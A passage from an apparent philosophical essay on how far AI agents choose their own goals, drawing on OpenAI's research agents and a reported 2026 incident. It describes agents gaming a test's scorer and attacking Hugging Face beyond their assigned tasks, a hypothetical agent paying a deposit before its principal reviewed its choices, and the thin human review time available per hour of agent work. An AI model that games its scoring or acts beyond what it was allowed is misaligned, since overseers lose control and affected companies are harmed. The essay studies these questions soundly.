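The dispute bears on what engineers should build. In *Toward Substantive Models of Rational Agency in the Design of Autonomous AI*, Wright and Sparks (2023) welcome Russell's proposal that machines should try to find out what people want instead of pursuing a fixed objective, but they think he remains too much of an instrumentalist. People sometimes want pointless or harmful things, and Wright and Sparks think a machine that served those wants efficiently would not be intelligent. They want machines to reason about which ends are good, though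 they do not claim that machines have or will ever have the freedom that Kantian autonomy requires.

Such a machine might object if the manager asked for a farewell that would humiliate Maria, which seems to be an advantage. But Wright and Sparks also hope to explain why machines should remain uncertain about our ends and so consult us, and Russell's version may be safer on this point. His machine asks the manager because she is the best source on what she wants. A machine trying to find out what is good would have less reason to ask her once it was confident of the answer. To keep the advantage without the danger, it would need to reason about whether her end is good but leave the decision to her, as human assistants do when they ask "are you sure?" and wait for a reply.

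### "People still set our research priorities"

In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI described how its own researchers were using AI agents. The company said it now has an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It added that "People still set our research priorities", and that staff also choose which findings to pursue and when to release a system or hold it back. Fortune (2026) described OpenAI as taking care to stress that humans remain in charge.

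If the statement is accurate, OpenAI's agents are not choosing the company's research aims, but it does not follow that they only plan. The manager who asked for a farewell also set the priority. Suppose a researcher asks an agent to find out whether a new training method makes a model more honest. She has chosen the question, but the agent may have to decide whether a model that answers "I'm not sure" when it has the right answer counts as honest, and the result could depend on that decision. She then judges whether to pursue a result whose meaning the agent has partly settled. If her task was well defined, as OpenAI says an intern's tasks are, she dealt with such cases in advance. But people often believe they have defined a task well until someone shows them a case they had not thought of.

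OpenAI sorted its agents' output using a scheme from the research group Epoch AI that divides AI research into deciding what to work on, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. High-level planning made up a minimal share of the text the agents produced. That share may understate how much the agents decided, since a decision can take very few words. An agent organising the farewell might write "dinner" once and then several pages about menus and allergies. OpenAI also found that people had intervened at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. The researchers were therefore steering their agents, but we cannot tell from this whether they were correcting the agents' methods or the agents' understanding of what the researchers wanted.

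It is also unclear how much they could check. OpenAI estimates that its research organisation uses 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. With an eight-hour day, that is 24.8 hours of agents' work per person each day. A researcher who spent two hours a day reviewing it would have just under five minutes for each hour of work. That might be enough to see whether a program runs, but a case like the honesty example would be easy to miss.

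OpenAI's leaders Altman and Pachocki (2026) describe the division of labour more broadly. They wrote in June, in *Built for broad benefit*, that a key long-term role for people "will be deciding what is worth doing". Yet the automated researcher that OpenAI hopes to have by March 2028 is meant to generate research questions with less human supervision, according to Business Report's *OpenAI’s AI agents are now outworking humans*, which cites Fortune. The two aims are compatible if people choose among the questions. But their choice would be limited to what the agent thought of, just as a manager who is offered a dinner or a gathering may never consider a book of letters.

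### What the agents in the Hugging Face incident were after

In July 2026 several hundred AI agents that OpenAI was testing on computer-security tasks attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated with a researcher from Redwood Research. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concludes that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the test's automatic scorer worked, not to steal the answers. METR is cautious about its findings, partly because it had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, which it describes as often unreliable.

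Many of the agents had tasks that an unintended fault in the test had made impossible. Aristotle says that people give up when they come upon an impossibility, but these agents looked for a way to get a passing score anyway. An instrumentalist could call all of this planning. Perhaps training had given the agents the end of scoring well, and learning about the scorer was a sensible step towards it.

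Even if she is right, the agents were not merely planning on OpenAI's behalf. "Get a passing score" fails Richardson's narrowing condition as a specification of "solve this task", because an agent could get the score without solving the task. The agents had substituted one end for another, and everything they planned after that served the substitute. Nor can we defend them by saying they read their instructions generously, since METR found that agents joined the attack despite recognising that it was outside their assigned tasks.

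METR also reports that some agents risked failing their own task by taking part in experiments to get information for the group. This looks more like adopting the success of the others as an end, which nobody had told them to do. An instrumentalist can reply that an agent whose own task was hopeless had little to lose and might benefit from whatever the group discovered. To decide between these descriptions, we would want to know whether agents also helped when they had nothing to gain. On either description, calling the agents' behavior "only planning" would not have reassured OpenAI, because the safety of planning depends on the end it serves, and OpenAI had not chosen this end.

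### What a scale of autonomy would need to record

The best-known scale of machine autonomy classifies cars by how much of the driving they do and whether a person has to be ready to take over. It can leave out the choice of destination, which is not part of driving. A similar scale for AI agents would be incomplete, because an agent given an ordinary request often has to choose part of the goal itself.

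OpenAI's step from "intern" to "researcher" comes closer, because an intern's tasks have to be well defined. But OpenAI also describes the tasks by how long they would take a person, and duration is a poor guide to how much an agent specifies. An agent might spend three days looking for the fault that makes a program crash, though anyone could tell whether it had succeeded. Another might settle Maria's guest list in a few seconds. The first agent is more autonomous in the engineers' sense, even though the second has decided more on someone else's behalf. Epoch's scheme separates deciding what to work on from the rest of research. But it sorts kinds of work, and the agent that had to decide what counts as honesty could have done so while designing or analysing the experiment.

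A scale that distinguished specifying from planning would have to consider what the principal had settled before the agent started, what the agent filled in, and whether she could still change those choices when she found out about them. For Maria's farewell, the scale would show the manager that she had settled the occasion and the budget, that the agent had chosen a dinner, the twelve guests and the evening, and that it had paid the deposit before she saw any of these choices. The email to payroll would need a separate entry.
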